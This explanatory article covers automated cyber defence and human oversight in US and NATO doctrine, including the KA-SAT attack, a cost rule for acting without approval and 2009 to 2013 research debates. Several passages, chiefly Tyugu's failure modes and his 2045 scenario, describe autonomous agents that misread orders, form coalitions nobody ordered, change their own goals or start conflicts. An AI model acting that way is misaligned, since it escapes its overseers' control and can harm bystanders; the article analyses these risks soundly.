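# Automated cyber defence and human oversight in military and alliance doctrine

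## What is automated in cyber defence, and where people decide

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to detect and respond to attacks on computer networks, sometimes before any person has looked at the evidence. Ordinary products have done a little of this for decades. Mail filters, for example, delete infected attachments without waiting for a person's approval. Armed forces and alliances want to automate much more, because intruders can cross a network faster than a duty officer can read a report about them. These forces must also keep a person answerable for what their software does. Some actions it could take, such as disabling a computer in another country, are of a kind that governments reserve for ministers and generals.

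### An hour on the Joint Staff's e-mail system

In August 2015 hackers sent 30,000 e-mails to a university on the American West Coast. Four went on to members of the Joint Staff, the roughly 3,500 officers and civilians who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and one recipient opened the message. Within an hour the hackers controlled the staff's unclassified e-mail system and had the passwords and electronic signatures of hundreds of senior officers. The director of the National Security Agency alerted the chairman, General Martin Dempsey. According to Dempsey's interview in CBS News' *Russian hack almost brought the U.S. military to its knees*, the only way to stop the attack was to take the network down. Replacing hardware and software took about two weeks. Officials later blamed Russia for the attack.

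The effect of delay is easier to see here than to measure. Cancelling one stolen password in the first minutes would have left one officer without e-mail for a morning, even if the alarm had been false. After an hour the intruders had hundreds of passwords, and the only remedy left was to disconnect everyone. CBS News did not report when the defenders first noticed the intrusion or how long anyone waited for an order. Distinguishing the two delays matters because an automated response saves the time that approval takes, but it cannot start until the intrusion is detected.

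The timing of the attack on the KA-SAT satellite network on 24 February 2022, the morning Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, is better documented. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the first malicious traffic at about 03:02 UTC. It came from modems inside Ukraine and was heavy enough to keep other modems from staying online. Staff at Viasat and at Skylogic, the company that ran the ground network, tried to force the hostile modems offline, but others kept appearing in their place. At about 04:15, about 73 minutes after the attack began, modems across much of Europe started to drop off the network, and tens of thousands went offline over the next 45 minutes or so.

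The intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network from which operators manage it, and sent the modems legitimate commands that overwrote their memory. Viasat traced that route only in the later investigation. Software that blocked the hostile traffic at 03:03 would not have stopped these commands, because the operator itself sends commands of that kind. The company also says that the attack hit a consumer part of the network and none of the government users it managed directly, so the network counts as military only because of the attack's consequences. Steinbrecher, in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, cites a Reuters report in which a Ukrainian official spoke of a "huge loss in communications" as the war began.

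Most figures for the pace of intrusions in general come from companies that sell protection. CrowdStrike (2026), a large American security firm, defines "breakout time" as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. It put the average for criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. Salivio (2026) reported in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that in one case data began to leave within four minutes. These figures describe criminals rather than armies, and the firm has an interest in alarming its customers, but even the average leaves little time for a phone call and a signed order.

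### The ladder of responses

Once software has raised an alarm, a defender can choose among responses that run from the harmless to the warlike.

| Response | Where it acts | How far the defender can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm | Own network | Fully; it costs an analyst's attention |
| Block traffic | Own network | Remove the block; messages lost in the meantime may stay lost |
| Revoke credentials | Own network | Issue new ones; the user cannot work until then |
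| Isolate a machine | Own network | Reconnect it; its services stop until then |
| Patch a machine | Own network | Usually, by restoring the old version; a bad patch can crash the machine first |
| Act on a relay in a third country | Someone else's computer | Technically, perhaps; the intrusion into another state has still happened |
| Strike the attacker's system | The adversary's computer | Sometimes technically; the adversary's reaction is beyond recall |

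A response outside one's own networks is an action on a computer that belongs to an adversary or a third party, taken to stop an attack. The target may be the attacker's own system or a relay, which is a machine through which the attacker routes traffic to hide its origin. The relay's owner is often a bystander who is unaware of the attack. Acting on either target requires attribution, which means working out who is behind an operation, technically, politically or legally. A defender can, however, block a hostile connection without knowing who opened it.

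Military usage classifies cyberspace operations as defensive or offensive by their purpose. *AJP-3.20*, NATO's 2020 doctrine, defines defensive operations, in nearly these words, as military action to preserve one's own freedom to use networks, and offensive operations as those that project power in or through networks to achieve military objectives. Running code on a foreign relay to stop an attack in progress can therefore count as defensive, but running the same code there for another purpose would be offensive.

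Who must approve a defensive action depends more on where it takes place than on what it is called. *JP 3-12*, the 2018 cyberspace operations doctrine of the US Department of Defense (DOD), separates action inside the defended network from action outside it. A standing order covers internal defence, including rerouting traffic and isolating and restoring compromised elements, so whoever finds a breach can take these measures immediately. Action outside the network without the computer owner's permission needs a separate military order and careful thought about its scope and the rules of engagement, the orders that say when and how a force may act. Under the doctrine, these external measures are normally non-destructive, typically affect the malicious activity rather than the machine behind it, and end when the threat does.

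The doctrine uses "countermeasures" for both internal and external measures. International lawyers use the word more narrowly, for an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may take to make another state stop its own unlawful act.

Within its own network, a command or agency may generally conduct defence as it sees fit, unless that would disrupt someone else's operations. A joint headquarters coordinates any action that affects more than one command. For example, a command can isolate its own mail server without this coordination unless another command's supply orders run through it. DOD discusses automation briefly and favours it, saying that automated procedures often give a better chance of initial success than manual ones because effects travel fast and there are so many elements to protect.

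### Who picks the action, and who approves it

Automated and autonomous software differ in kind, although the terms are often used as if they differed only in degree. Automated software follows fixed rules, such as "If any machine contacts this address, cut it off." Scherrenburg explains in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, a paper for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, that rule-based algorithms always produce the same result for a given input. An autonomous agent observes, plans and chooses its own actions towards a goal. If the goal is to keep the supply server running and get the intruder out, the agent might move the service elsewhere, reset passwords or leave a decoy for the intruder to find.

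A commander can read a rule beforehand and know what it will do, but not whether it will suit the situation. According to Scherrenburg, the danger of such automation arises when circumstances fall outside its preset limits. An agent may cope better with those circumstances, but the commander can approve only its goal and the tools it may use, and must accept some uncertainty about how it will use them to reach that goal.

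Approval is a separate matter. An automated response is an action that software takes against a detected threat without waiting for a person to approve that action, and a simple rule can produce one as easily as an agent can. Conversely, an agent may plan a whole campaign against an intruder and then wait for permission at every step. The usual terms describe where the person stands:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens.
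- With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

Scherrenburg writes that prevailing military doctrine keeps people in the loop "for most activities". In his own cyber example, people have less control, because a detection system recognises a phishing e-mail and blocks it before alerting the security team. The team is on the loop only in a rather weak sense, since the block takes effect in a fraction of a second and a supervisor can only undo it. That is good enough for a blocked e-mail, but when an action cannot be undone, the right to stop it is useful only if the supervisor has enough time to use it.

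The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. It is the demand that people understand, direct and answer for what a military system does. An officer who clicks "approve" on thousands of alarms a day is in the loop but has very little meaningful control.

Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions under stated conditions. The American standing order for internal defence is an example. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, wants governments to pre-authorise defensive agents to take a limited set of actions, such as blocking connections, revoking credentials, isolating systems and redirecting traffic. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would still need government authorisation. People still decide under this scheme, but they approve a category of actions without seeing the individual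 cases in which the software will act.

### When acting without approval pays

A simple rule shows what is at stake in drawing up such a category. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is true. Let *D* be the damage that speed avoids, meaning only the harm an attacker would do between the alarm and the moment a person would have decided. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong action. Waiting loses *D* when the alarm is true, and acting at once loses *C* when it is false. Acting without approval therefore pays when

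*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*). The second form gives the certainty that each response requires.

The problem is *p*, because attacks make up a tiny share of the events on a network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military network records 10 million events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. A good detector catches nine in ten attack events and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Each day it will raise 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the probability that any single alarm is true is 9 in 10,009, or 0.09 per cent. An officer reviewing every alarm would get one about every nine seconds, day and night.

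Suppose that a real attacker does 100,000 euros' worth of damage if the software waits half an hour for a person to decide, and that wrongly blocking a connection costs 20 euros in lost work. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that an attack is real is above 0.02 per cent. When the alarm goes off, that chance is 0.09 per cent, so the software should block at once, even though it will be wrong more than a thousand times for every time it is right. Over a day, the false blocks cost about 200,000 euros and the correct ones save 900,000.

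Now let the response be to isolate a supply server, at a cost of 5,000 euros if the alarm is false. The required certainty rises to 4.8 per cent, and the same alarm falls far short. The defender can wait for a person or look for more evidence. If a second detector of the same quality, working independently, must also agree, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain each day. The probability is then 45 per cent, and isolation pays. (Independence is a generous assumption, since one odd but harmless software update can easily set off both.)

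We can assume that an error in a strike on the attacker's system costs a billion euros, a figure that represents disabling a hospital in a neutral country or starting a conflict with a state that had done nothing.

| Response | Cost if wrong (euros) | Certainty needed | One detector (0.09%) | Two detectors (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a connection | 20 | 0.02% | Act | Act |
| Isolate a supply server | 5,000 | 4.8% | Wait | Act |
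| Strike the attacker's system | 1,000,000,000 | 99.99% | Wait | Wait |

An automatic strike is harder to justify than it appears in the table. For a block, *p* is the chance that there is an attack, but for a strike the target must also be the right machine. If the defender is 90 per cent sure of the target, a *p* of 45 per cent falls to about 40. *D* also shrinks, because a block may already have stopped the damage, leaving the strike to prevent only what the block could not.

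The rule can also give the opposite answer. If the attack were about to blind an air-defence network, nothing done at home could stop it, and half an hour's delay would also cost a billion, then 50 per cent certainty would be enough. Anyone who wants to delegate action abroad to software needs a case roughly like this one. DOD lists similar factors for deciding whether a response abroad may extend to physical damage: how certain the attribution is, how much harm the threat has done or will probably do, and whether open hostilities exist or are close.

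The formula leaves out several things, some of which favour automation and some of which count against it. It assumes that the reviewer never errs. If a tired officer approves a fifth of the false alarms, waiting saves only four-fifths of *C*, which strengthens the case for automation. The formula also treats each alarm as a separate event, which makes automation look better than it is. A faulty rule that isolates one server by mistake can isolate every similar server in the same second, and an attacker who has learned what triggers the isolation can set it off on purpose. Nobody has a sound way to measure the harm of a wrong strike, either. An organisation can count its past mistakes and adjust for actions at the bottom of the ladder, but there are hardly any mistakes to count at the top.

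### What NATO defends and what its members own

NATO occupies only part of this ladder. It declared cyberspace a domain of operations in 2016, alongside air, land and sea, but each member remains responsible for its own cyber defences (NATO, 2019). The alliance's Cyber Security Centre in Mons, Belgium, protects NATO's own networks, and NATO plans to develop it into an Integrated Cyber Defence Centre by 2028, according to the Atlantic Council. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported that by December 2026 the alliance was using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

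The means of acting on anyone else's computers belong to NATO's members, who may lend the results to the alliance as "sovereign cyber effects" while keeping command of them. In keeping with this division, NATO's transformation command (HQ SACT, 2026) asked industry for ways to fit effects supplied by others into NATO's planning and ruled out proposals to develop cyber effects. NATO can therefore automate blocking or isolation on its own networks on its own authority, but a member state would have to agree to carry out a strike.

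It is becoming harder to say where NATO's own network ends. After a conference at its headquarters in November 2026, the alliance acknowledged that its ability to communicate, move forces and sustain operations depends increasingly on civilian and commercial systems outside military control (*NATO grapples with civilian tech reliance as cyber defence plans intensify*, The Brussels Times, 2026). To isolate a machine in a commercial data centre, NATO may have to phone the company that owns it.

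## First studies of machine response, 2009 to 2012

By 2009 the US Air Force had drafted a concept for a "Cyber Control System" that would respond to attackers automatically. A committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, considered the proposal that year in *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics Regarding U.S. Acquisition and Use of Cyberattack*, edited by Owens, Dam and Lin. The study examined when the United States should attack computers and who should decide. The committee had no specific information about actual American capabilities, so it relied on public documents, testimony and hypothetical cases.

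### Conditions for striking back

The National Academies' *Overview, Findings, and Recommendations* expressed some sympathy for hitting back at attackers. A defender who relies on firewalls and patches must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once and faces no penalty for failed attempts. The report used "active defence" for two responses to this problem: disabling the attacker's means of attack, which it called neutralisation, and imposing a penalty on the attacker. It compared the change with arming the police. Officers who carry guns, unlike those who only wear bulletproof vests, need training, rules of engagement, a chain of command and a way to tell criminals from bystanders, and someone must be liable when they shoot the wrong person.

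The American military already claimed the authority to neutralise attacks. Rear Admiral Betsy Hight, from the task force that defended DOD's networks, told the committee that the head of US Strategic Command could order defensive operations against systems outside those networks. The National Academies' *A Military Perspective on Cyberattack* lists the limits she described. Such an operation was a last resort, and the task force first looked for a police force or an internet company that could stop the attack. The attack had to impair a mission or an ongoing operation, so spying and mere inconvenience did not qualify. The response could address only that attack.

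Hight's example of a legitimate target was the controller of a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that was crippling a military network. DOD sometimes cared more about stopping such an attack than about learning who was behind it. The committee did not know how often, if ever, Strategic Command had used this authority.

The committee wanted tighter conditions, under which the damage had to be serious enough, and success likely enough, to justify the political risk. It thought only the highest levels of government could judge this. It also suggested that other methods should have failed or be expected to fail, and that the response should be as narrow as possible. Because the highest levels of government are slow, the committee conceded that delegation under clear rules of engagement might be the only way to combine senior decisions with a prompt response, provided the authority did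 not go too far down the chain of command.

The National Academies committee accepted what is now called pre-authorisation for officers, but would not extend it to software. It described an automated response as "the ultimate in delegation of authority" and was "highly skeptical" of it because the software might hit the wrong target or escalate a conflict by accident.

The two reasons it gave do not quite support that distinction, since a hurried officer can also hit the wrong target. A better reason appears among the questions the committee left open. The law of armed conflict requires a force to weigh the military value of an attack against the harm to bystanders, and the committee asked whether a force could do this properly without a person's involvement. If it could not, an officer with five minutes has something to contribute that software lacks, though the distinction matters much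 less if the officer would only confirm what is on the screen.

### Mistaken identity and speed

The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* describes a hypothetical case in which intruders plant dormant programs in the control systems of the American power grid, and the trail leads to an invented country called Zendia. Zendia's government may have ordered the intrusion, or junior officers may have acted on their own. The culprits could also be private citizens, terrorists on Zendian soil, or another country routing its traffic through Zendia. The address of the last computer in the chain is consistent with all of these possibilities. The report also cites a real incident, Solar Sunrise in February 1998, in which parties in the United States used compromised computers abroad.

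In the story, intelligence sources point to Zendia with moderate confidence. The Americans replace the planted programs they can find with harmless imitations. Months later, during a quarrel over a reconnaissance plane, Zendia tries to activate the programs. The United States floods only the controlling computer with traffic, to cut it off from the internet, but Zendia still publicly denounces the response as an unprovoked escalation.

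A defender may be able to identify an attacker but not reach the attacking machine, or the reverse. Retaliation requires attribution, but neutralisation requires only an access path, meaning a technical route to the machine. In theory this favours automation, because a program might stop an attack without identifying the attacker, which is the hardest part of the problem. The committee agreed that neutralising an unknown attacker could sometimes be reasonable.

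The machine a defender can reach is often only one relay in a chain, and the attacker may have planted evidence on it that implicates somebody else. If the defender disables it, the attacker may use another route. Even the true controller can move automatically to a new machine, as a mobile missile launcher drives off after firing.

A counterattack is justified as a way to stop harm in progress, but tracing the chain takes time. If the attack has ended by the time the defender finds the source, there is nothing left to neutralise. Automating the identification, assessment and response would save time, but the committee thought that it "may well increase the likelihood of errors". The committee did see one way to respond both quickly and fairly accurately. An adversary who attacks the same facility repeatedly leaves traces each time, and after enough investigations the defender may recognise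 the next attack at its start.

The committee thought that how much error is tolerable depends on the state of the world. In a crisis, leaders might accept a greater risk of a mistaken response, just as they would be more willing to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. But it also warned that a response is more likely to cause escalation when tensions are high. In the rule for acting without approval, a crisis raises both *D*, the damage that speed avoids, and *C*, the cost of a mistake, and it is far from obvious that *D* rises more.

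The committee also had little faith in human judgement under pressure. A former Justice Department official told it that he had seen government officials declare high confidence about the source, intent and scope of an attack and be wrong on every point. Approval could also take too long. During the Kosovo conflict, American planners considered attacking computer networks, but permission sometimes came too late for the operation to be useful. A senior officer called the whole information campaign "a big wind-up to an underhand throw." These were planned offensive operations, and a defender would have far less time.

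### What artificial intelligence could do in 2011

Enn Tyugu, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, took up the technical question of whether a machine could supply any of the missing judgement. He did so for the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training body in Tallinn that is supported by its sponsoring countries and is outside NATO's command structure. His eleven-page survey, *Artificial intelligence in cyber defence* (Tyugu, 2011), sorted the methods then in use into six families.

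Neural nets are programs made of many simple linked units, and training on examples adjusts the strength of the links. A net trained on enough normal and hostile traffic can tell the two apart very quickly. Defenders used such nets to detect intrusions, worms and spam. A net's output comes without reasons, which matters little when the software is rejecting an e-mail but more when it is about to shut down a headquarters.

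In an expert system, specialists write down what they know as rules, and the program chains the rules together to produce advice it can explain. In cyber defence, these systems helped people choose protective measures, and earlier researchers had tried using them to detect intrusions. Their weakness is that somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

Intelligent agents (the autonomous agents of the previous section) were still mostly experimental. In simulations, teams of cooperating agents had defended networks against floods of traffic from many computers at once. Tyugu thought that a "cyber police" of mobile agents was possible in principle, once somebody had solved the legal and commercial problems.

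The other three families are general techniques, often used within a larger program. Search tries out possible moves and their consequences, as a chess program does, and suits a contest in which attacker and defender take turns. Learning uses data to improve a program's performance, for instance by finding patterns in unlabelled network records. In constraint solving, a planner lists the conditions an answer must meet (keep the supply server reachable, cut off the infected machines, use only the two technicians on duty), and the program looks for one that meets them.

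Tyugu found that useful applications already existed, above all neural nets at the perimeter, where a network meets the outside world. Intelligent decision support, software that helps a commander choose what to do, was still an unsolved problem because it needs wide knowledge. This split matches the ladder of responses fairly well. A neural net could learn which connections to block from traffic alone, but whether to isolate a server depends on what the server is for and who needs it at the time, which the traffic does not show.

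Even the favourable results for perimeter defence call for some caution, because a neural net that does well in published research can still raise mostly false alarms on a real network. The American committee had been more pessimistic two years earlier, observing that legitimate users "do all kinds of unusual things" and that computer scientists had failed for decades to find a general way to distinguish unusual behaviour from hostile behaviour.

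Attackers could use the same methods. Tyugu wrote in the abstract of a later talk that a future cyber weapon was highly probable to be an autonomous agent with some ability to plan. The abstract refers readers to the 2011 conference.

### What it means to control an agent

Such an agent would need orders. At the Tallinn centre's conference the next year, two papers gave different accounts of what controlling a cyber weapon involves. Both are in the proceedings, *2012 4th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (Czosseck, Ottis and Ziolkowski, eds., 2012).

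Robert Fanelli of US Cyber Command and Gregory Conti of the US Military Academy, writing in a personal capacity, used "control" to mean confining a weapon's effects to a lawful target. They proposed describing the target by its location, function and owner, and then listing the features by which the weapon could recognise it. They also proposed ways to supervise the weapon, such as commands to start, stop or redirect it, time limits, and limits on how far it may copy itself.

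Fanelli and Conti tried the method on Stuxnet, the program that many analysts believe a state built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet spread widely, but it interfered with machinery only where it found a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers. It then waited until the equipment had run within a set range of speeds for almost 13 days. They concluded that this targeting would have been precise enough to be lawful within an armed conflict.

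Nearly all of Stuxnet's precision came from conditions its makers had written in advance. It did try to contact a command server, but its makers apparently meant it to reach closed networks, where such a call would be unlikely to get out. The case is therefore better evidence for delegation within preset limits than for live supervision. It also makes delegation look better than it might in defence, because Stuxnet's makers knew the target in extraordinary detail, whereas a defender under surprise attack may know nothing about the relay except its address.

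Tyugu's paper at the same conference was more worried. Tyugu treated control as a loop in which commands produce behaviour, behaviour has effects, and information about the effects comes back to whoever gives the commands. Because an agent makes its own plan, he foresaw several ways in which the loop could fail:

- The agent misreads an order. Tyugu expected this to be the commonest failure and the easiest to prevent, by keeping the command language simple and checking it thoroughly.
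- The agent misreads its situation. This is harder to avoid, because its designers cannot foresee every system it will meet. He suggested letting it operate only on platforms they know.
- The agent gets its priorities wrong. A false alarm might make it act as a frightened person does, dropping important work to deal with a threat that does not exist.
- People lose contact with the agent. Tyugu suggested that it might destroy itself after a set time without orders.
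- Agents form unwanted coalitions. Agents that negotiate among themselves can arrive at joint behaviour that nobody ordered, and their controllers may see only part of the conversation.

If defending agents are built to delete themselves after losing contact, an attacker who can cut the link for long enough can remove them just when the defenders need them. Tyugu also thought that agents might need built-in back doors so that their owners could force them to stop, but an enemy might find those back doors.

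In 2011, with authorisation from the US Department of Justice, the Internet Systems Consortium and the FBI took over the servers that controlled a criminal botnet called Coreflood and sent shutdown commands to the infected computers. The American committee had described much the same method in 2009, as a slower but more careful alternative to flooding a botnet's controller with traffic. The Coreflood operation needed a court order, so people approved the whole class of commands before any computer received one. To Tyugu, the operation also showed how easily an opponent can take over command servers. A military agent that takes orders over a network has the same weakness.

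Tyugu ended with a deliberately extreme scenario set in 2045, in which defenders have given their agents so much freedom to set goals that the agents start a conflict, apparently against a coalition of agents from several countries, and diplomats have to resolve it. He called this possible in principle but had no experimental evidence of how likely it was. Work on self-directed defensive software had reportedly begun, and he cited press reports that Japan's defence ministry had been developing a virus since 2008 to find and eliminate other viruses.

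He advised placing strict constraints on what agents may do and testing them carefully. He thought it was practically impossible to prove mathematically that an intelligent weapon was safe for its own users or that it would always obey the constraints.

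## NATO research debates automation, 2013 and 2014

In June 2013 the Tallinn centre devoted its annual conference to automated methods in cyber conflict. Tyugu had surveyed what artificial intelligence could do for defenders two years earlier, and now lawyers, officers and engineers debated how much of it to allow. Gabriel Jakobson and Rain Ottis, two of the programme committee's chairs, wrote the foreword to the proceedings, NATO CCD COE's *2013 5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2013). They thought automated analysis and decision-making would be central to any workable defence, because defenders had to watch tens of thousands of networks and perhaps millions of devices. They wrote that reducing the human role in the loop could speed up reactions, improve detection of unusual behaviour and perhaps even shift the strategic balance, but would also create new security problems,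 many with serious legal and moral consequences.

One contributor, the Italian consultant Alessandro Guarino, knew of no truly autonomous agent outside classified work. Writers on delegation had nothing to test, so they argued mostly from law, history and analogy.

### An immune system for networks

Janine Hiller of Virginia Tech's business college made the mildest case for delegation. Her paper *Legal Aspects of a Cyber Immune System* took up an idea that computer scientists had been discussing since the 1990s, defending a network roughly as a body defends itself. Software continuously compares all traffic with known patterns and isolates or disables anything that looks hostile, under rules that people wrote beforehand. It then records the attack and shares the record with other networks.

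An immune system for computer networks would have to act before anyone was sure who was behind an attack. The Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected 90 per cent of its hosts in ten minutes. Some companies already had parts of such a system for their own use. By 2011 Facebook ran about 20 billion checks a day on 2,000 servers to stop crimes such as the use of stolen passwords.

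Hiller found that the legality of all this depends on who runs the system. A government that takes down a website may owe the owner notice and a hearing. If it reads the contents of messages to look for malicious code, protections for privacy and free speech also apply. An internet provider has more freedom to act, because its customers agree to terms of use and American law lets it monitor traffic to keep the service working. She therefore favoured giving the job to providers, whose contracts with customers would in effect authorise action in advance. Providers would need protection from lawsuits when they acted in good faith, and customers would need a way to get mistakes corrected.

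She suggested that automation might calm international disputes, because if the software treats every threat alike, no government has decided to act against a particular country. A provider might also need less certainty about attribution than a state does.

Hiller's case is persuasive for blocking and quarantine inside the provider's own network, but it weakens quickly once the software acts on anyone else's computer. A foreign ministry whose servers have stopped working will want to know what happened and who encouraged the provider to install the system. It has little reason to be reassured that the software had no hostile intent. The owner of a hijacked computer also loses no less because a company disabled it. Hiller herself warned that software entering a private computer without permission may violate the owner's property rights, even if its purpose is to disarm a criminal.

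### Answering for a machine's decision

The problem is harder for military commanders, who can be criminally responsible for violations of the law of armed conflict that result from what they do or fail to do. If software chose the response in a fraction of a second, it is not obvious what the commander did or failed to do that would make them responsible.

In *Autonomous Decision-Making Processes and the Responsible Cyber Commander*, Jody Prescott of the West Point Center for the Rule of Law argued that a commander could still answer for such a decision if the software was designed to comply with both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He wanted work on such software to begin immediately.

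Prescott reached this view largely by eliminating the alternatives. He started from a 2010 dissertation by Daryl Caudle, an American naval officer, who had surveyed 21 officers with experience of cyber operations. They described unclear lines of authority and too few graded responses. Their rules of engagement were "nascent and generally untested" and lacked practical definitions of a hostile act or hostile intent. They also thought the required certainty of attribution was arbitrary and unrealistically high.

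Prescott then looked for ways to give such officers more time. Decoy systems could warn them of an attack early, and sensors inside an adversary's networks could warn them earlier still, although the adversary might mistake the sensors for an attack. Several commanders could work in parallel, each with technical, political and legal advisers, and pass the riskier cases to more senior colleagues. That might save minutes, and displays suited to how each commander thinks might save a little more. He also considered connecting commanders' brains to their computers, but this raised ethical problems and might let an enemy attack the commander through the connection.

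Even combined, these measures would not make a person as fast as software. Prescott therefore turned to the debate about armed robots for arguments about machine decisions. Supporters say that software does not get tired or angry, can process more information than a person, and does not distort new facts to fit existing beliefs. They add that it might report violations that soldiers would conceal out of loyalty. Critics answer that emotion can restrain people from killing, and that operators are often reluctant to challenge a machine. They also doubt that software can weigh military advantage against harm to civilians, and note that complicated programs do things their makers did not expect.

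Some of these arguments don't apply well to computer networks. An officer looking at a list of network addresses, for example, is unlikely to hold back out of pity for the person targeted.

Prescott's argument by elimination is also incomplete. If people are too slow, something faster would be useful, but it doesn't follow that software can apply the law. Much of what Caudle's officers complained about had little to do with speed. They lacked a definition of a hostile act, and a programmer would need the same definition to write the software. An officer who is unsure can ask for a ruling, but the software would apply the programmer's guess every time. Prescott also noted that the same response can have different effects in very similar circumstances, which makes it harder to approve a class of responses in advance.

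It is unclear how much speed a commander needs. Prescott wrote of operations moving at almost the speed of light. Individual messages do move that fast, but intrusions usually take many steps. Judging by CrowdStrike's breakout times, extra teams of advisers might well be enough against the average intruder, but they would be useless against the fastest.

In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that increasing use of autonomous systems might gradually cause the armed forces to lose moral skill. If judgement needs practice, an officer who has only ever watched software make decisions may not recognise the one that ought to be stopped, and would then be a human on the loop in name only. The warning assumes that officers already have this skill, which is doubtful at least for cyber operations. Caudle's officers averaged little more than a year's experience of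 making decisions in cyber warfare, so the likelier problem is that their successors will never acquire the skill.

### Agents that attack, and ways to confine them

Guarino's paper, *Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence*, set a strict standard for calling software autonomous. An agent must sense its surroundings and act on them over time in pursuit of a goal. It must also have an internal model of those surroundings, a way of ranking outcomes, and the ability to learn. By this standard Stuxnet was not an autonomous agent, because it had no map of the network it was on, it learned nothing, and its makers had fixed the criteria for its targets in advance.

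He expected that agents would first prove useful for reconnaissance. An agent could look for weaknesses in a network, write the code to exploit them and plan a route inside. A group of agents could share what they found and work without a central controller, so defenders would have to find and remove every agent. The main attraction for an attacker would be needing much less intelligence beforehand, because the agents would collect it themselves.

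The people who launch an agent may not know which technique it will use or even exactly which system it will attack, which raises the question of who is responsible for what it does. Guarino thought this uncertainty would give military leaders "the broadest possible extent of plausible deniability". He wanted them to give an agent precise instructions before each mission and build in safeguards. He also suggested that a future treaty might require identifying marks in an agent's code, as military drones carry national markings.

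Guarino's account of the safeguards does not fit his definition of an agent. He wrote that precise targeting should not be difficult, because the operator can specify the addresses that make up the target network or describe the target's technical features. But he also said that an agent may change its goals as it learns. To prevent the agent from changing its targeting limits too, they would have to sit in separate code that it could not alter, and Guarino did not describe any. Defenders could also search for the identifying marks, so a country that obeyed the treaty would make its own agents easier to catch.

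David Raymond, Gregory Conti, Tom Cross and Robert Fanelli examined such restrictions in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation of Cyber Weapons*. The paper extended the work on confining a weapon's effects that Fanelli and Conti had presented in Tallinn the year before. The four reviewed 18 malicious programs released between 1982 and 2012 and listed the ways the programs' makers had restrained them.

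They called a control passive if the program checks its surroundings and decides what to do by built-in rules, and active if someone outside sends it an order. A program can also combine the two, for example by checking that it has reached the right kind of machine and only then asking for instructions. Passive controls were often quite simple. The Melissa virus of 1999 sent itself to no more than 50 entries in a victim's address book, and the first version of the Conficker worm spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. Gauss, discovered in 2012, had a more ingenious control. Its makers encrypted the harmful part, and the program tried to build the key from details of the computer it was on, so that only the intended machine could unlock it.

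Raymond and his colleagues concluded that careful design can confine a weapon to specific systems and greatly reduce unwanted damage, but some of their own examples are discouraging. The author of the Morris worm of 1988 made it check whether a computer was already infected, to limit how much of the machine's capacity it used. He also programmed it to ignore the answer one time in seven, to make it harder to eradicate. The worm copied itself much faster than he had expected and slowed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

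Even Stuxnet's controls only partly worked. It was supposed to delete itself from a memory stick after three infections and from a computer after 21 days, but neither control functioned, and it spread to several countries. The limits on damage did work, and it did nothing to machines that lacked the equipment it targeted. A government that wants its operation to stay secret needs to limit spread as well as damage.

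The four authors also admitted that control can be only as good as the intelligence behind it. This sits badly with Guarino's expectation that agents would be attractive because they need so little intelligence in advance. An armed force can have a precisely confined weapon or one that it can launch at a network it barely knows, and an automatic counter-attack on an unfamiliar relay would be of the latter sort. (Very precise controls have a drawback of their own, since they may tell investigators who made the weapon and what it was for.)

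### Automatic counter-attack

In *Cyber Deception and Autonomous Attack*, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force officer, examined counter-attack under the law on deception in war. He was one of the experts who produced the *Tallinn Manual*, published that year, which restates how international law applies to cyber warfare. The law has long permitted ruses such as decoys and false radio messages. It forbids perfidy, which means killing or injuring an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for example under a white flag. Boothby argued that this distinction would still apply in cyberspace.

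The manual's experts had disagreed about whether an attacker can commit perfidy against a machine. They considered an attacker who kills an enemy commander by tricking the computer in the commander's pacemaker. A majority thought this was perfidy, while a minority thought that perfidy requires deceiving a human mind.

Boothby's more troubling example for automated responses involves a neutral country. During a war, an attacker e-mails a worm that appears to come from the neutral government. Reproducing the neutral state's flag would break the law, but the experts could not agree on whether merely using its government's domain name would. If the victim's software automatically strikes back at the neutral state, that is on the face of it an unlawful use of force, and a much clearer breach than using the domain name.

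In another example, a hacker puts false data into the enemy's shared picture of the battlefield, so that troops appear to be in or near a small town. The enemy attacks the town and kills civilians. Boothby thought that the hacker had arguably not broken the rule against perfidy. Software that acted on the data automatically would make the same mistake before anyone could question the data, though Boothby did not say that the attack in his example was automatic.

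Boothby advised seeking confirmation through diplomatic channels before using force in response, whether by cyber or other means. This is sensible before a retaliatory strike but doesn't help stop an attack that will be over in an hour. One of his examples is puzzling. He thought an automatic response would probably be unlawful even if the falsely accused state were already fighting on the attacker's side, although the victim would normally be at war with that state anyway. He defended the existing law, but ended by asking, without answering, how commanders could still distinguish soldiers from civilians if deception became so common that they could rely on little or none of their information.

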